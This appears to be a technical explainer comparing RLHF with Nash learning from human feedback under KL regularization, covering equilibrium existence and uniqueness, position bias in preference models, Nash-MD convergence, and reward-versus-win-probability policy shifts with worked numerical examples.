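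Munos and colleagues argue that the near-even mixture better represents a divided population. That seems right for this example, but Nash policies don't always change smoothly or represent minorities. Kim and colleagues consider two responses that raters prefer with probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. Both RLHF and the Nash policy always give the more popular response, and both switch completely when ε changes sign. The methods agree here because Bradley–Terry can fit any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 when there are only two responses. Pásztor and colleagues add that randomness can be undesirable when an application needs consistent answers.

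Raters can also create a cycle by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of raters rank the responses y1, y2, y3, 45% rank them y2, y1, y3, and 25% rank them y3, y1, y2. RLHF and the Nash policy both select y1, which is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score. If the 45% falsely report the ranking y2, y3, y1, y3 rises above y1 in the majority preferences, which creates a cycle. Under uniform sampling, RLHF then switches entirely to y2, the group's favourite. The Nash policy becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so it returns y2 40% of the time, but also returns y3, the group's least favourite, 10% of the time.

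### Agreement without Bradley–Terry

In Liu and colleagues' four-response example from the previous section, y4 narrowly beats three responses that form a cycle. The average win probabilities against the other three responses are 0.480 for y1, 0.493 for y2, 0.507 for y3 and 0.520 for y4. With uniform sampling, y4 has the highest fitted reward, and the two methods agree exactly.

This agreement also depends on the data. Response y3 beats y1 with probability 0.54 and y4 beats y1 with probability 0.53, but y4 does better than y3 against every other response. On average, y3 does better than y4 when y1's share of the sampled responses exceeds y2's share by more than 1/2.

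As the previous section showed, when no comparisons tie and the reward has a single highest response, the two policies coincide without a penalty exactly when that response is the Condorcet winner. For the fitted reward, this means that there must be a Condorcet winner c with

P(c ≻ s) > P(y ≻ s) for every other response y.

For the Nash policy to equal the reward-maximizing policy, the response that beats every other one must also have the best average result against the sampled responses. If several responses tie for the highest fitted reward, a Nash policy maximizes that reward exactly when it gives only those responses.

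The policies coincide under every sampling distribution that includes all the responses if and only if c is dominant, meaning that no response does better than c against any opponent. If c is dominant, it has the highest average win rate under every such distribution, because it does at least as well as any other response against each opponent and strictly better against c itself. If c is not dominant, some response y does better than c against some opponent z, and y has a higher average win rate than c when z is sampled often enough.

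Bradley–Terry preferences always have a dominant response unless there is a tie at the top, but other preferences can have a dominant response too. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3, and a fourth beats each of them with probability 0.7. The fourth response is dominant, so the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy both select it, regardless of which responses developers sample more often. This holds even though no reward can reproduce the cycle among the other three.

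## Does the regularized game always have exactly one equilibrium?

With the KL penalty, the preference game has exactly one equilibrium for every τ above zero if preferences are antisymmetric and the players can choose any policy over a finite set of responses. Without the penalty, the game always has a Nash policy but may have many.

Munos and colleagues define the regularized payoff of π against π' as

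P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ).

Each player is penalized for moving away from μ and gains when the opponent does. The opponent receives P_τ(π' ≻ π), so the two payoffs still add up to 1. A player can't change the opponent's penalty, so the last term doesn't affect either player's choice, and the equilibria are the same as when each player's payoff includes only its own penalty. By Proposition 1 of the same paper, this game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

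### Why an equilibrium exists

A policy has an infinite penalty if it assigns positive probability to a response that has probability zero under μ. We can therefore consider only policies over μ's support, the responses that have positive probability under μ. With finitely many responses, these policies form a closed and bounded set that contains every mixture of its members, and P_τ is continuous on it.

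The win probability of a mixture of two policies is the average of their win probabilities, while the KL divergence of a mixture is at most the average of their divergences. Each player's payoff is therefore concave in that player's own policy and convex in the opponent's. Sion's minimax theorem (1958) then guarantees a pair of policies at which the first player can't raise P_τ(π ≻ π') and the second can't lower it. By antisymmetry, the second player's payoff is 1 − P_τ(π ≻ π'), so neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and the pair is an equilibrium.

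Munos and colleagues give this argument and add another in Appendix E, based on a theorem Rosen proved in 1965. The theorem requires each player's payoff to be continuous, and concave in that player's own policy, but the payoffs don't need to sum to 1. An equilibrium therefore exists even without antisymmetry, though it may not be the only one.

### The fixed-point equation

Suppose the opponent's policy π' is fixed. A player's own choice of π then affects only

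Σ π(y) P(y ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ).

This is the RLHF objective with the win probability P(y ≻ π') in place of the reward, so the same derivation gives a unique best reply, π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). In equilibrium each policy is the best reply to the other. If both players use the same policy, it satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Unlike the RLHF closed form, this equation has π on both sides, so we still have to solve it for π.

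Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Let μ be (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and τ be 0.1. Solving the equation numerically gives a policy of about (0.475, 0.174, 0.352). Because μ puts most of its weight on A, C, which usually beats A, ends up above its reference probability of 0.2, and B, which usually loses to A, ends up below it. If μ is uniform instead, the solution is the uniform policy for every τ, because each response wins exactly half the time against that policy.

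### Why there is only one

We first show that the two players must use the same policy. Let π and π' be their policies in some equilibrium. Taking logarithms of the two best-reply equations and subtracting gives

τ log(π(y)/π'(y)) = P(y ≻ π') − P(y ≻ π) + c,

where c is the same for every y. Now multiply both sides by d(y) = π(y) − π'(y) and sum over y. The constant disappears because d sums to zero, and the left-hand side becomes τ times the sum of the two KL divergences:

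τ [KL(π, π') + KL(π', π)] = − Σ Σ d(y) d(y') P(y ≻ y').

Subtracting 1/2 from every preference doesn't change the double sum, again because d sums to zero. The numbers P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 form an antisymmetric matrix, because swapping y and y' reverses the sign. Each term therefore cancels with its swapped counterpart, and the total is zero. Neither KL divergence can be negative, so both are zero and π = π'.

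Every equilibrium policy therefore solves the fixed-point equation. If π and ρ are two solutions, the same steps give

τ [KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π)] = Σ Σ d(y) d(y') P(y ≻ y'), with d = π − ρ.

The right-hand side is zero for the same reason, so π = ρ. There is exactly one equilibrium, and its policy is the regularized Nash policy, π_τ. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, credit Ye and colleagues (2024) with proving that the equilibrium is unique and that both players use the same policy. When there are several prompts, the argument applies to each prompt with positive probability. The game does not constrain the policy on the others.

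### Noisy players

The equilibrium gives every response in μ's support a positive probability, since the exponential in the fixed-point equation is never zero. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives the lower bound π_τ(y) ≥ μ(y) e^(−1/τ). By the same reasoning, π_τ(y) is at most μ(y) e^(1/τ), because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their main text-summarization experiments. At that value, the bounds allow the equilibrium to raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of up to e^125, or about 10^54.

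Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify an equilibrium of this form as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. In the standard logit version, a player's odds between two options are exp((difference in payoff)/τ), so τ measures how noisy the choices are. The regularized Nash policy has this form when μ is uniform, and any other μ multiplies these odds by its own odds between the two options. The penalty developers add to keep a model near its starting point therefore has the same effect on the equilibrium as noise in the players' decisions.

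Some games have more than one quantal response equilibrium. For instance, when players gain by making the same choice, there can be an equilibrium near each shared choice. The preference game has only one because one player's gain is the other's loss.

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study the same game with any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose graph curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic. The game still has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and its value is still 1/2. The equilibrium is also still unique, because the left-hand side of the calculation above stays positive for two different policies. But under other penalties, the equilibrium policy may give some responses zero probability. Lee and colleagues mention Tsallis entropy, which can lead to policies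 with many such zeros.

### What happens when an assumption fails

If τ is zero, the uniqueness calculation reduces to 0 = 0 and no longer constrains the policies. The game can then have many equilibria, for example when several responses tie for best.

The theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium only among policies restricted to μ's support. If μ never gives the Condorcet winner as a response, the regularized Nash policy never does either, however small τ is.

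The uniqueness result also depends on both players being judged by the same raters. Vojnović considers several models, each trained on its own group's preferences while competing against the others' current policies. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and he reports a case with two models and three equilibria. But if every model's τ is above 1/2, the equilibrium is unique whatever the groups prefer, because each model's policy depends too weakly on the others' to allow more than one.

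#### A preference model that favors the first response

Antisymmetry can fail even with a single group of raters, because people and models may favor a response for its position. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) traces observations of this bias back to 1969. With human raters, showing each pair in random order solves the problem, because it makes P antisymmetric by construction. A learned preference model is more troublesome. Munos and colleagues always show their model the response from the policy in training first.

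Let M(y, y') be the model's probability of choosing y over y' when y comes first, and define the order bias of a pair as

b(y, y') = [M(y, y') + M(y', y) − 1]/2.

If a developer trains a policy on M as though it were antisymmetric, the possible end points are the solutions of the fixed-point equation with M in place of P. Repeating the uniqueness calculation for two such solutions gives

τ [KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π)] = Σ Σ d(y) d(y') b(y, y').

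The right-hand side is still zero if the bias is the same for all pairs, or if it is the sum of one term for y and another for y'. In the latter case the solution is unique, but the bias may change it. The bias can threaten uniqueness only if it depends on the particular combination of responses.

Suppose two responses, y1 and y2, are equally good. The preference model picks each half the time when comparing them, but picks the first copy 90% of the time when comparing two copies of the same response. With a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, there are three solutions. One gives each response half the time, and the other two each give a different response about 98% of the time. A policy that nearly always gives y1 sustains itself, even though y1 is no better than y2, because y1 scores 0.9 against another y1 while y2 scores only 0.5.

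A larger penalty removes the extra solutions. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence, the sum of the two divergences is at least (Σ |d(y)|)². The right-hand side is at most that same quantity times half the range of the order bias b. So the solution is unique whenever τ exceeds half the range of b. In the example, the bias runs from 0 to 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2, and there are three solutions when τ is below it. At τ = 0.008, the proof guarantees a unique solution only if the bias varies by less than 0.016 between pairs. Beyond that, the proof doesn't rule out several solutions, though there may still be only one.

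Developers can deal with this in several ways. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) randomizes the order of responses while training the preference model, which reduces the bias but may not remove it for every pair. Averaging the two orders with the formula [M(y, y') + 1 − M(y', y)]/2 removes it, but requires two evaluations of the model per comparison. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) uses this formula to convert any table of comparison probabilities into an antisymmetric one. A developer can also build antisymmetry into the model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each response by a vector and combines the vectors so that swapping the responses always reverses the sign of the score, and such a model can still represent any cycle.

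#### Infinitely many responses

A limit on response length makes the set of possible texts finite. Without a limit, the existence proof needs another source of compactness, which means that every sequence of policies has a subsequence converging to a policy in the set. For example, if the responses are all the positive whole numbers and the larger number always wins, the game without a penalty has no Nash policy, because a large enough number beats any given policy almost every time.

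With the penalty, this example has exactly one equilibrium. Every best reply satisfies π(y) ≤ e^(1/τ) μ(y), and since μ's probabilities add up to 1, this bound prevents a policy from moving much of its probability to ever larger numbers. The policies that satisfy the bound form a compact set, so Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the fixed-point equation has a solution. The uniqueness calculation carries over without change. The same argument works for any countable set of responses.

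#### A limited set of policies

The penalty doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when a network can represent only some policies. In the earlier example, the only available policies were three that beat each other in a cycle, each drawing uniformly from three of the numbers 1 to 9, and the game had no equilibrium. If μ is uniform over the nine numbers, each of these policies has a KL divergence of log 3 from μ, so the two players' penalties cancel in every match and the game still has no equilibrium, whatever the value of τ.

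This set isn't convex, because it doesn't contain every mixture of its members. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with inequalities about small changes of policy instead of the fixed-point equation, and their argument also works for a closed, convex set of policies that doesn't include every distribution. The equilibrium in such a set is still unique, though it may not satisfy the fixed-point equation. A network's policies don't necessarily form such a set, and theoretical work often assumes that this problem doesn't arise. Nan and colleagues, for example, assume that the available policies include μ, the equilibrium, and nearly every intermediate policy that their algorithm aims for.

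### Which Nash policy remains as the penalty vanishes

The regularized game has exactly one Nash policy, π_τ, for every τ above zero. At τ = 0 the game may have more than one Nash policy, and as τ falls to zero, π_τ approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ.

To see why, let ν be any Nash policy of the game without a penalty, restricted to responses in μ's support. Switching from π_τ to ν can't pay in the regularized game, so

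P(ν ≻ π_τ) − τ KL(ν, μ) + τ KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ 1/2.

But ν wins at least half the time against every policy, so P(ν ≻ π_τ) is at least 1/2. This leaves

KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(ν, μ).

At every τ, the regularized Nash policy is at least as close to μ as any Nash policy is. We also need to know that it approaches the Nash set. Comparing π_τ with the policy that always gives y, as in the Bradley–Terry case, shows that

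P(y ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)).

Vojnović states the same bound for the response least likely under μ, which limits the margin by which any policy can beat π_τ. With τ = 0.008, a response that μ gives one time in a million can beat π_τ at most about 61% of the time. As τ goes to zero, the right-hand side falls to 1/2 for every response, so any limit of π_τ is a Nash policy. By the previous inequality, no other Nash policy is closer to μ in KL divergence. Only one Nash policy can be closest, because the Nash policies form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex, so π_τ converges to it.

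When several responses tie for the highest reward under Bradley–Terry, the Nash policy closest to the reference policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities for those responses. It is therefore also the limit of the RLHF policy as the regularization goes to zero.

In the earlier example where a response D ties with all three members of the cycle, the Nash policies are those that give A, B and C equal probability, and D can have any share. If μ is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), minimizing the divergence from μ gives about (0.181, 0.181, 0.181, 0.457). D's share rises from 40% to 46%, although no rater group favors D over any other response on balance. This happens because the cycle forces A, B and C to be equal, and moving some probability to D reduces the divergence under that constraint. Two developers with identical raters but different reference policies would generally end up with different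 shares.

Without a penalty, the policy that training reaches can also depend on where it starts. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) uses the same projection, the Nash policy with the smallest KL divergence from a given policy, to predict where its algorithm converges. From a uniform start, the predicted policy is the Nash policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. The result assumes that every response has positive probability in at least one Nash policy.

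### Computing the equilibrium

The fixed-point equation suggests an algorithm that starts from any policy and repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best reply to it. Vojnović shows that this converges when τ is above 1/2, with the distance to the equilibrium shrinking by a factor of at least 2τ in each round. For small τ it can fail to converge, as in the three-response cycle with a uniform μ, where the equilibrium is the uniform policy. To first order, each round rotates a small deviation from the equilibrium and multiplies the deviation's length by √3/(18τ). If τ is below about 0.096, the deviation grows and the policies spiral away from the equilibrium.

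Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, takes smaller steps. It is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that limit how far each update moves a distribution. At step t, with step size η, it first mixes the current policy with the reference:

m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).

It then uses m both as the starting point and as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m)).

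The convergence proof tracks KL(π_τ, π_t). For the mixing step, Munos and colleagues show that

KL(π_τ, m) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ, π_t) + ητ [KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(m, μ)].

For the update from m to π_{t+1}, a standard inequality for mirror descent gives

KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_τ, m) + η [1/2 − P(π_τ ≻ m)] + 2η²,

where 1/2 is the win probability of m against itself. When we combine the two, the bracketed terms add up to η[1/2 − P_τ(π_τ ≻ m)]. This can't be positive, because the equilibrium policy gets at least 1/2 against every opponent in the regularized game. What remains is

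KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ, π_t) + 2η².

Each step removes a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence and adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size the algorithm would settle near the equilibrium but not generally at it, since its opponent is m and not the current policy. The steps therefore have to shrink. With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), induction on t gives

KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

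This bound applies to the latest policy. Older methods such as fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the opponent's past policies, guarantee convergence only for the average over all rounds, and keeping many past versions of a language model takes a lot of storage. The bound also doesn't depend on how small a probability μ gives any response. Munos and colleagues contrast this with MTPO, a later algorithm that uses the current policy instead of m as the opponent. MTPO's latest policy also converges, but at a speed that depends on μ's smallest positive probability.

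The factor of 1/τ² makes the bound weak when the penalty is small. With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. Training in the summarization experiments lasts 10,000 steps. With τ = 0.008, the bound after that many steps is still about 12.5, too large to show that a policy is near the equilibrium.

Those experiments also used a modified algorithm. Munos and colleagues took gradient steps on a network's parameters, held the share of μ in the mixture constant, and mixed the distributions one token at a time, which doesn't give the same result as mixing whole responses. When a larger language model judged the summaries, results were best when μ's share was between 0.125 and 0.375. Playing against the current policy alone or against μ alone did worse.

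The theorem also assumes that the algorithm has access to the exact win probabilities. Nan and colleagues study the case where it must estimate them from comparisons of its own responses. They construct an example in which INPO, a simpler method based on the same kind of update, needs a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with 1/τ, because the responses that would expose the policy's weaknesses almost never appear in its samples. Their alternative trains a second policy to look for such responses, and its guarantee has no exponential dependence on 1/τ.

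## With a KL penalty, do the two still coincide under Bradley–Terry?

If RLHF and the regularized game use the same penalty weight τ > 0, they give different policies even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unless all responses in μ's support have the same reward. In that case, both policies equal μ.

The two solutions derived earlier, which Vojnović sets out one after the other, differ in a single term:

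RLHF policy: π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Regularized Nash policy: π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

A reward can be any number, but a win probability has to lie between 0 and 1.

### Two responses

Suppose there are only two responses, and the reward of y1 is higher than that of y2 by Δ. Their win probabilities against a policy π are

P(y1 ≻ π) = π(y1)/2 + π(y2) σ(Δ),

P(y2 ≻ π) = π(y1) (1 − σ(Δ)) + π(y2)/2.

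Subtracting the second line from the first gives (π(y1) + π(y2)) (σ(Δ) − 1/2), which equals σ(Δ) − 1/2 because the two probabilities sum to 1. This difference doesn't depend on the policy, so with two responses we can write down the Nash policy without solving an equation.

RLHF shifts the log-odds of y1 against y2 by Δ/τ from their value under μ, while the game shifts them by (σ(Δ) − 1/2)/τ.

| How often y1 beats y2 | RLHF shift | Nash shift | Penalty weight at which RLHF matches Nash |
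|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41/τ | 0.10/τ | 4.05τ |
| 90% | 2.20/τ | 0.40/τ | 5.49τ |
| 99% | 4.60/τ | 0.49/τ | 9.38τ |
| 99.9% | 6.91/τ | 0.499/τ | 13.84τ |

The Nash shift stays below 1/(2τ), however much better y1 is. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the Nash policy gives y1 at most about 62% of the time, while the RLHF policy's probability of giving y1 approaches 100% as the reward gap grows.

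### Any number of responses

With more responses the policy no longer drops out, but we can still bound the shift. Take any two responses y and y' in μ's support, with r(y) higher than r(y') by Δ. Then

P(y ≻ π) − P(y' ≻ π) = Σ π(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − σ(r(y') − r(z))].

Each bracket is the rise of the logistic function over an interval of length Δ. The slope of σ at t is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is 1/4 at t = 0 and smaller everywhere else. So each bracket is positive and less than Δ/4. It is also less than 1, because σ itself stays between 0 and 1. Averaging over z and dividing by τ gives

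0 < Nash shift < Δ/(4τ) and Nash shift < 1/τ.

The RLHF shift between the same two responses is Δ/τ. The Nash shift therefore has the same sign but is less than a quarter as large, so the policies differ whenever two responses in μ's support have different rewards. The Nash shift gets close to its cap of 1/τ only if most of the policy's probability is on responses that nearly always lose to y and nearly always beat y'. Against y and y' themselves, each bracket is below 1/2.

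Because the signs agree, the log-ratios to the reference rank the responses by reward under both methods, but the methods differ in how far they shift probability toward higher-reward responses. The bound doesn't require π to be the equilibrium, so it also applies when a developer trains against a fixed opponent, such as μ, with the win probability as the payoff.

At equal τ, the RLHF policy gives more probability to higher-reward responses than the regularized Nash policy π does. The ratio of the RLHF policy to π is proportional to exp((r(y) − P(y ≻ π))/τ), which increases with the reward because the win probability P(y ≻ π) rises less than a quarter as fast as r(y). Under Bradley–Terry, a response with higher reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so the RLHF policy beats π more than half the time.

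This is consistent with the Nash policy being unbeaten in the regularized game, because that game also penalizes distance from μ, and the RLHF policy is always farther from μ than the Nash policy. As we move gradually from the Nash policy to the RLHF policy, the KL divergence from μ rises throughout, because each step shifts probability toward the responses whose log-ratios are already highest.

### The running example

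This table uses the three responses with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and a uniform μ. Its Nash rows are numerical solutions of the fixed-point equation.

| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, τ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| Nash, τ = 1 | 0.272 | 0.417 | 0.311 |
| RLHF, τ = 4 | 0.255 | 0.442 | 0.303 |
| RLHF, τ = 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Nash, τ = 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.944 | 0.040 |
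| RLHF, τ = 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.973 | 0.023 |

We can check the second row by hand. Against the policy (0.272, 0.417, 0.311), the three responses win with probabilities of about 0.281, 0.708 and 0.413. The exponentials of these probabilities are 1.325, 2.029 and 1.511, and dividing each by their sum gives the same policy.

At τ = 1, RLHF makes y2 nine times as likely as y1, while the Nash policy makes it only about 1.5 times as likely. The RLHF policy beats the Nash policy in 62% of comparisons, but its KL divergence from μ is 0.377, compared with 0.017 for the Nash policy. Its payoff against the Nash policy in the regularized game is therefore only about 0.26.

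Lowering τ to 0.1 brings both policies closer to always giving y2. The RLHF policy then gives another response only about three times in ten million, while the Nash policy still does so more than one time in twenty.

With the lopsided reference policy used earlier, μ = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and τ = 1, the Nash policy raises the probability of the best response from 5% to only about 7%, while RLHF raises it to 31%.

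### Can a different penalty weight for RLHF repair the match?

So far both methods have used the same τ, but τ multiplies a quantity on a different scale in each, so there is no particular reason to keep it equal. The Nash policy may just be an RLHF policy with a heavier penalty.

That is true for two responses, where RLHF with penalty weight τΔ/(σ(Δ) − 1/2) gives exactly the regularized Nash policy, as in the last column of the first table. But this weight depends on Δ, which varies between prompts, and developers normally train a language model with one penalty weight for all prompts. If raters prefer the better response 60% of the time on one prompt and 99% of the time on another, matching the regularized Nash policy requires a weight of 4.05τ on the first and 9.38τ on the second.

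#### Small reward gaps

When all the gaps are small, a weight of about 4τ works for every prompt. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, and so

P(y ≻ π) ≈ 1/2 + r(y)/4 − (average reward of π)/4.

The policy π now appears only in a term that is the same for every y, so normalization removes that term. This leaves π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/(4τ)), which is the RLHF policy with KL coefficient 4τ.

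How good the approximation is depends on how one-sided the comparisons are. If no response beats another with probability above p, the slope of σ stays between p(1 − p) and 1/4 over the relevant range. With p = 0.6 the lower limit is 0.24, so every Nash shift is at least 96% of the RLHF shift at 4τ. With p = 0.9, as in the running example, the guarantee is only 36%. At τ = 1, RLHF at 4τ gives (0.255, 0.442, 0.303), which is closer to the Nash policy than the guarantee requires but still overshoots it. This happens because a Nash shift is always smaller than the RLHF shift at 4τ, so the exact weight, where one exists, is always above 4τ.

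#### Three or more reward levels

For the two policies to match exactly, the Nash shift must be the same multiple of the reward gap for every pair of responses. This means that the points on a plot of the win probability P(y ≻ π) against the reward r(y) must lie on a straight line. With two distinct reward levels they always do, and with k levels they must satisfy k − 2 conditions.

In the running example at τ = 1, the RLHF weight that matches the Nash policy's probability ratio differs slightly between pairs. It is 5.10 for y2 and y3, 5.15 for y2 and y1, and 5.28 for y3 and y1. Because these are so close, RLHF at 5.15 reproduces the Nash policy to three decimal places, though not exactly. At τ = 0.1, the weights for the same pairs are 0.47, 0.54 and 0.80. RLHF with a weight of 0.5 gives (0.012, 0.942, 0.047), so y2 has about the right probability, but y3 is four times as likely as y1, compared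 with about 2.4 times under the Nash policy.

The two policies can match exactly. As τ rises from 1, the three required weights cross at τ ≈ 1.96, where all three are about 10.1. This match depends on the particular rewards and on μ being uniform, and a small change in either would move the crossing.

Suppose the rewards are evenly spaced at 0, 1 and 2. Because the logistic function is symmetric, the three points lie on a line, as an exact match requires, exactly when the Nash policy gives the best and worst responses equal probability. A uniform μ cannot produce this, because the equilibrium always favors the better response relative to μ. The reference has to favor the worst response by just enough to cancel the effect of training. With τ = 1, a reference of about (0.403, 0.329, 0.268) does this. The Nash policy is then uniform, and so is the RLHF policy with a KL weight of about 4.90.

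So retuning τ often brings the two policies close on a single prompt. With three or more reward levels, it makes them equal only by coincidence, and a τ that happens to work for one prompt does not help with others.

### What happens when the rewards grow

Multiplying all the rewards by a constant c has the same effect on RLHF as dividing τ by c, so every shift grows in proportion to c, without limit. Under Bradley–Terry, it also makes the raters more unanimous as c grows, because odds of 9 to 1 become 9^c to 1. The win probabilities can only approach 0 and 1, so once they are close, raising c further hardly changes the game.

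| Rewards multiplied by | RLHF policy, τ = 1 | Nash policy, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.083, 0.750, 0.167) | (0.272, 0.417, 0.311) |
| 2 | (0.012, 0.942, 0.047) | (0.252, 0.445, 0.303) |
| 10 | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) | (0.236, 0.454, 0.310) |

The last Nash policy in the table matches the limit to three decimal places. Even if raters unanimously preferred y2 to everything else, the Nash policy would produce it only 45% of the time.

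Vojnović points out that τ in the game is measured against a quantity of order one. A developer can therefore tell roughly what a given τ permits without knowing the rewards. In RLHF, the same τ may restrict the policy tightly or hardly at all, depending on the size of the reward gaps.

The cap also affects how much errors in the preference estimates change the policy. Suppose a response really wins 99% of the time and developers estimate 99.9%, which is an easy mistake because telling these rates apart takes hundreds of comparisons. The RLHF shift is then too large by 2.3/τ, and the Nash shift by only 0.009/τ. If every recorded rater prefers one response to the other, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and no finite penalty weight will keep the RLHF policy near μ.

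However, the cap discards information about how strong a preference is, and this can change the outcome. Vojnović gives an example in which three models, each with its own Bradley–Terry rewards, update by averaging one another's policies. One model, with a quarter of the influence, prefers y0 to y1 by 6 units of reward. The other two, with three quarters between them, prefer y1 by 1 unit. Weighting the rewards by influence favors y0, by 1.5 to 0.75. If win probabilities are used instead, the first model's preference counts as at most 1/2 above an even chance, and y1 comes out ahead by about 0.17 to 0.125. With a single shared reward, as in the rest of this section, the cap can compress the distance between two responses but can't reverse their order.

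### Comparing policies at equal distance from the reference

We can also compare the two policies at the same KL divergence from μ instead of the same τ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, for both methods, a solution under a fixed KL limit is also a solution with a KL penalty of some weight. We can therefore choose RLHF's penalty weight so that its policy has the same KL divergence from μ as the Nash policy.

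Each policy is then the best by its own standard. The RLHF policy has the highest expected reward of any policy no further from μ, because a policy with more reward and no more divergence would have a higher value of J. For the regularized Nash policy π_τ, the equilibrium condition says that for any rival π',

P(π_τ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ [KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(π', μ)].

If π' is no further from μ than π_τ is, the right-hand side is at least 1/2. So if the RLHF and Nash policies differ but are equally far from μ, the RLHF policy has the higher expected reward, yet raters choose the Nash policy's responses at least half the time.

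An example with two prompts shows where the difference comes from. The prompts are equally common, and each has two responses that μ gives with equal probability. On the close prompt, raters prefer the better response two times in three. On the clear prompt, they prefer it 99 times in 100. With τ = 0.2 in the game, RLHF needs a KL weight of about 1.64 to have the same average KL divergence.

| How often the policy gives the better response | Close prompt | Clear prompt |
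|---|---|---|
| Nash, τ = 0.2 | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| RLHF, τ = 1.64 | 60.4% | 94.3% |

RLHF puts more of its divergence on the clear prompt, where the reward gap is nearly seven times as large. In the game, the clear prompt counts only about three times as much as the close one, so the Nash policy spreads its changes more evenly. RLHF has the higher average reward, 2.38 to 2.36, while the Nash policy wins 50.2% of comparisons. These margins are small, but they favor different policies, as they did when the available policies were restricted and there was no penalty.

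Matching distances also gives the Nash policy a guarantee in terms of reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* considers raters who may have different utilities, all between 0 and 1, and who follow Bradley–Terry with rewards equal to β times their utility. The regularized Nash policy then achieves at least a fraction

(2/β) · (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β))

of the best average utility available to any policy no further from μ, apart from sampling error. Halpern and colleagues report that this guarantee is the best possible for a method that sees only anonymous comparisons, and that it holds for every reference policy and every strength of regularization. If we scale the running example so that the utilities run from 0 to 1, β is log 9 and the fraction is about 73%. The real loss there is far smaller, under 0.1% at τ = 0.1, since the guarantee has to cover raters who disagree about what is good.

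### Does the difference show up in training?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, come close to testing this. They treat RLHF and NLHF as members of one family, in which the payoff is an increasing function of the win probability, and note that with a KL penalty the choice of function changes the optimal policy. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on two preference datasets, with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They fixed the opponent at the starting model, so this was not the full game, but the quarter bound still applies.

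The relevant runs took their preferences from a Bradley–Terry reward model and used either the reward or the win probability as the payoff. At equal KL weights, the reward version should move further from the starting model and win more often against it. It did so in six of eight comparisons. On the OpenAssistant dataset with a weight of 0.1, for example, it won 66.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the win-probability version. In other cases the gap was within the margin of error.

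That is weak support at best. The exact solutions should also win more often as the penalty weight falls, but the trained models did not. Zhang and Ranganath found that a run's training loss predicted its win rate better than its payoff or penalty weight did. At this scale, imperfect optimization can easily hide the difference between the two targets.

Munos and colleagues also compared Nash-MD with an RLHF baseline on summarization. The larger model that judged the summaries preferred the best Nash-MD version to RLHF 60% of the time. They warn against using this result to rank the methods, because Nash-MD used a learned preference model and RLHF used a learned reward model. Even with perfect models, comparing the methods at the same τ would not be fair, because the two policies would end up at different distances from the reference.

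### Why published statements seem to conflict

Liu and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry, both methods lead to the Condorcet winner in the limit as τ tends to zero. Munos and colleagues correctly state that the two objectives differ in constrained or regularized settings, even when Bradley–Terry holds perfectly. These claims are compatible because the theorem concerns only the limit.

Zhang and Ranganath similarly showed that, without a penalty, every increasing function of the win probability leads to the same optimum under Bradley–Terry. Munos and colleagues supported their statement with the restricted version of the running example and didn't compute the equilibrium with an ordinary KL penalty. The quarter bound covers that case and shows that the difference appears at every positive τ.

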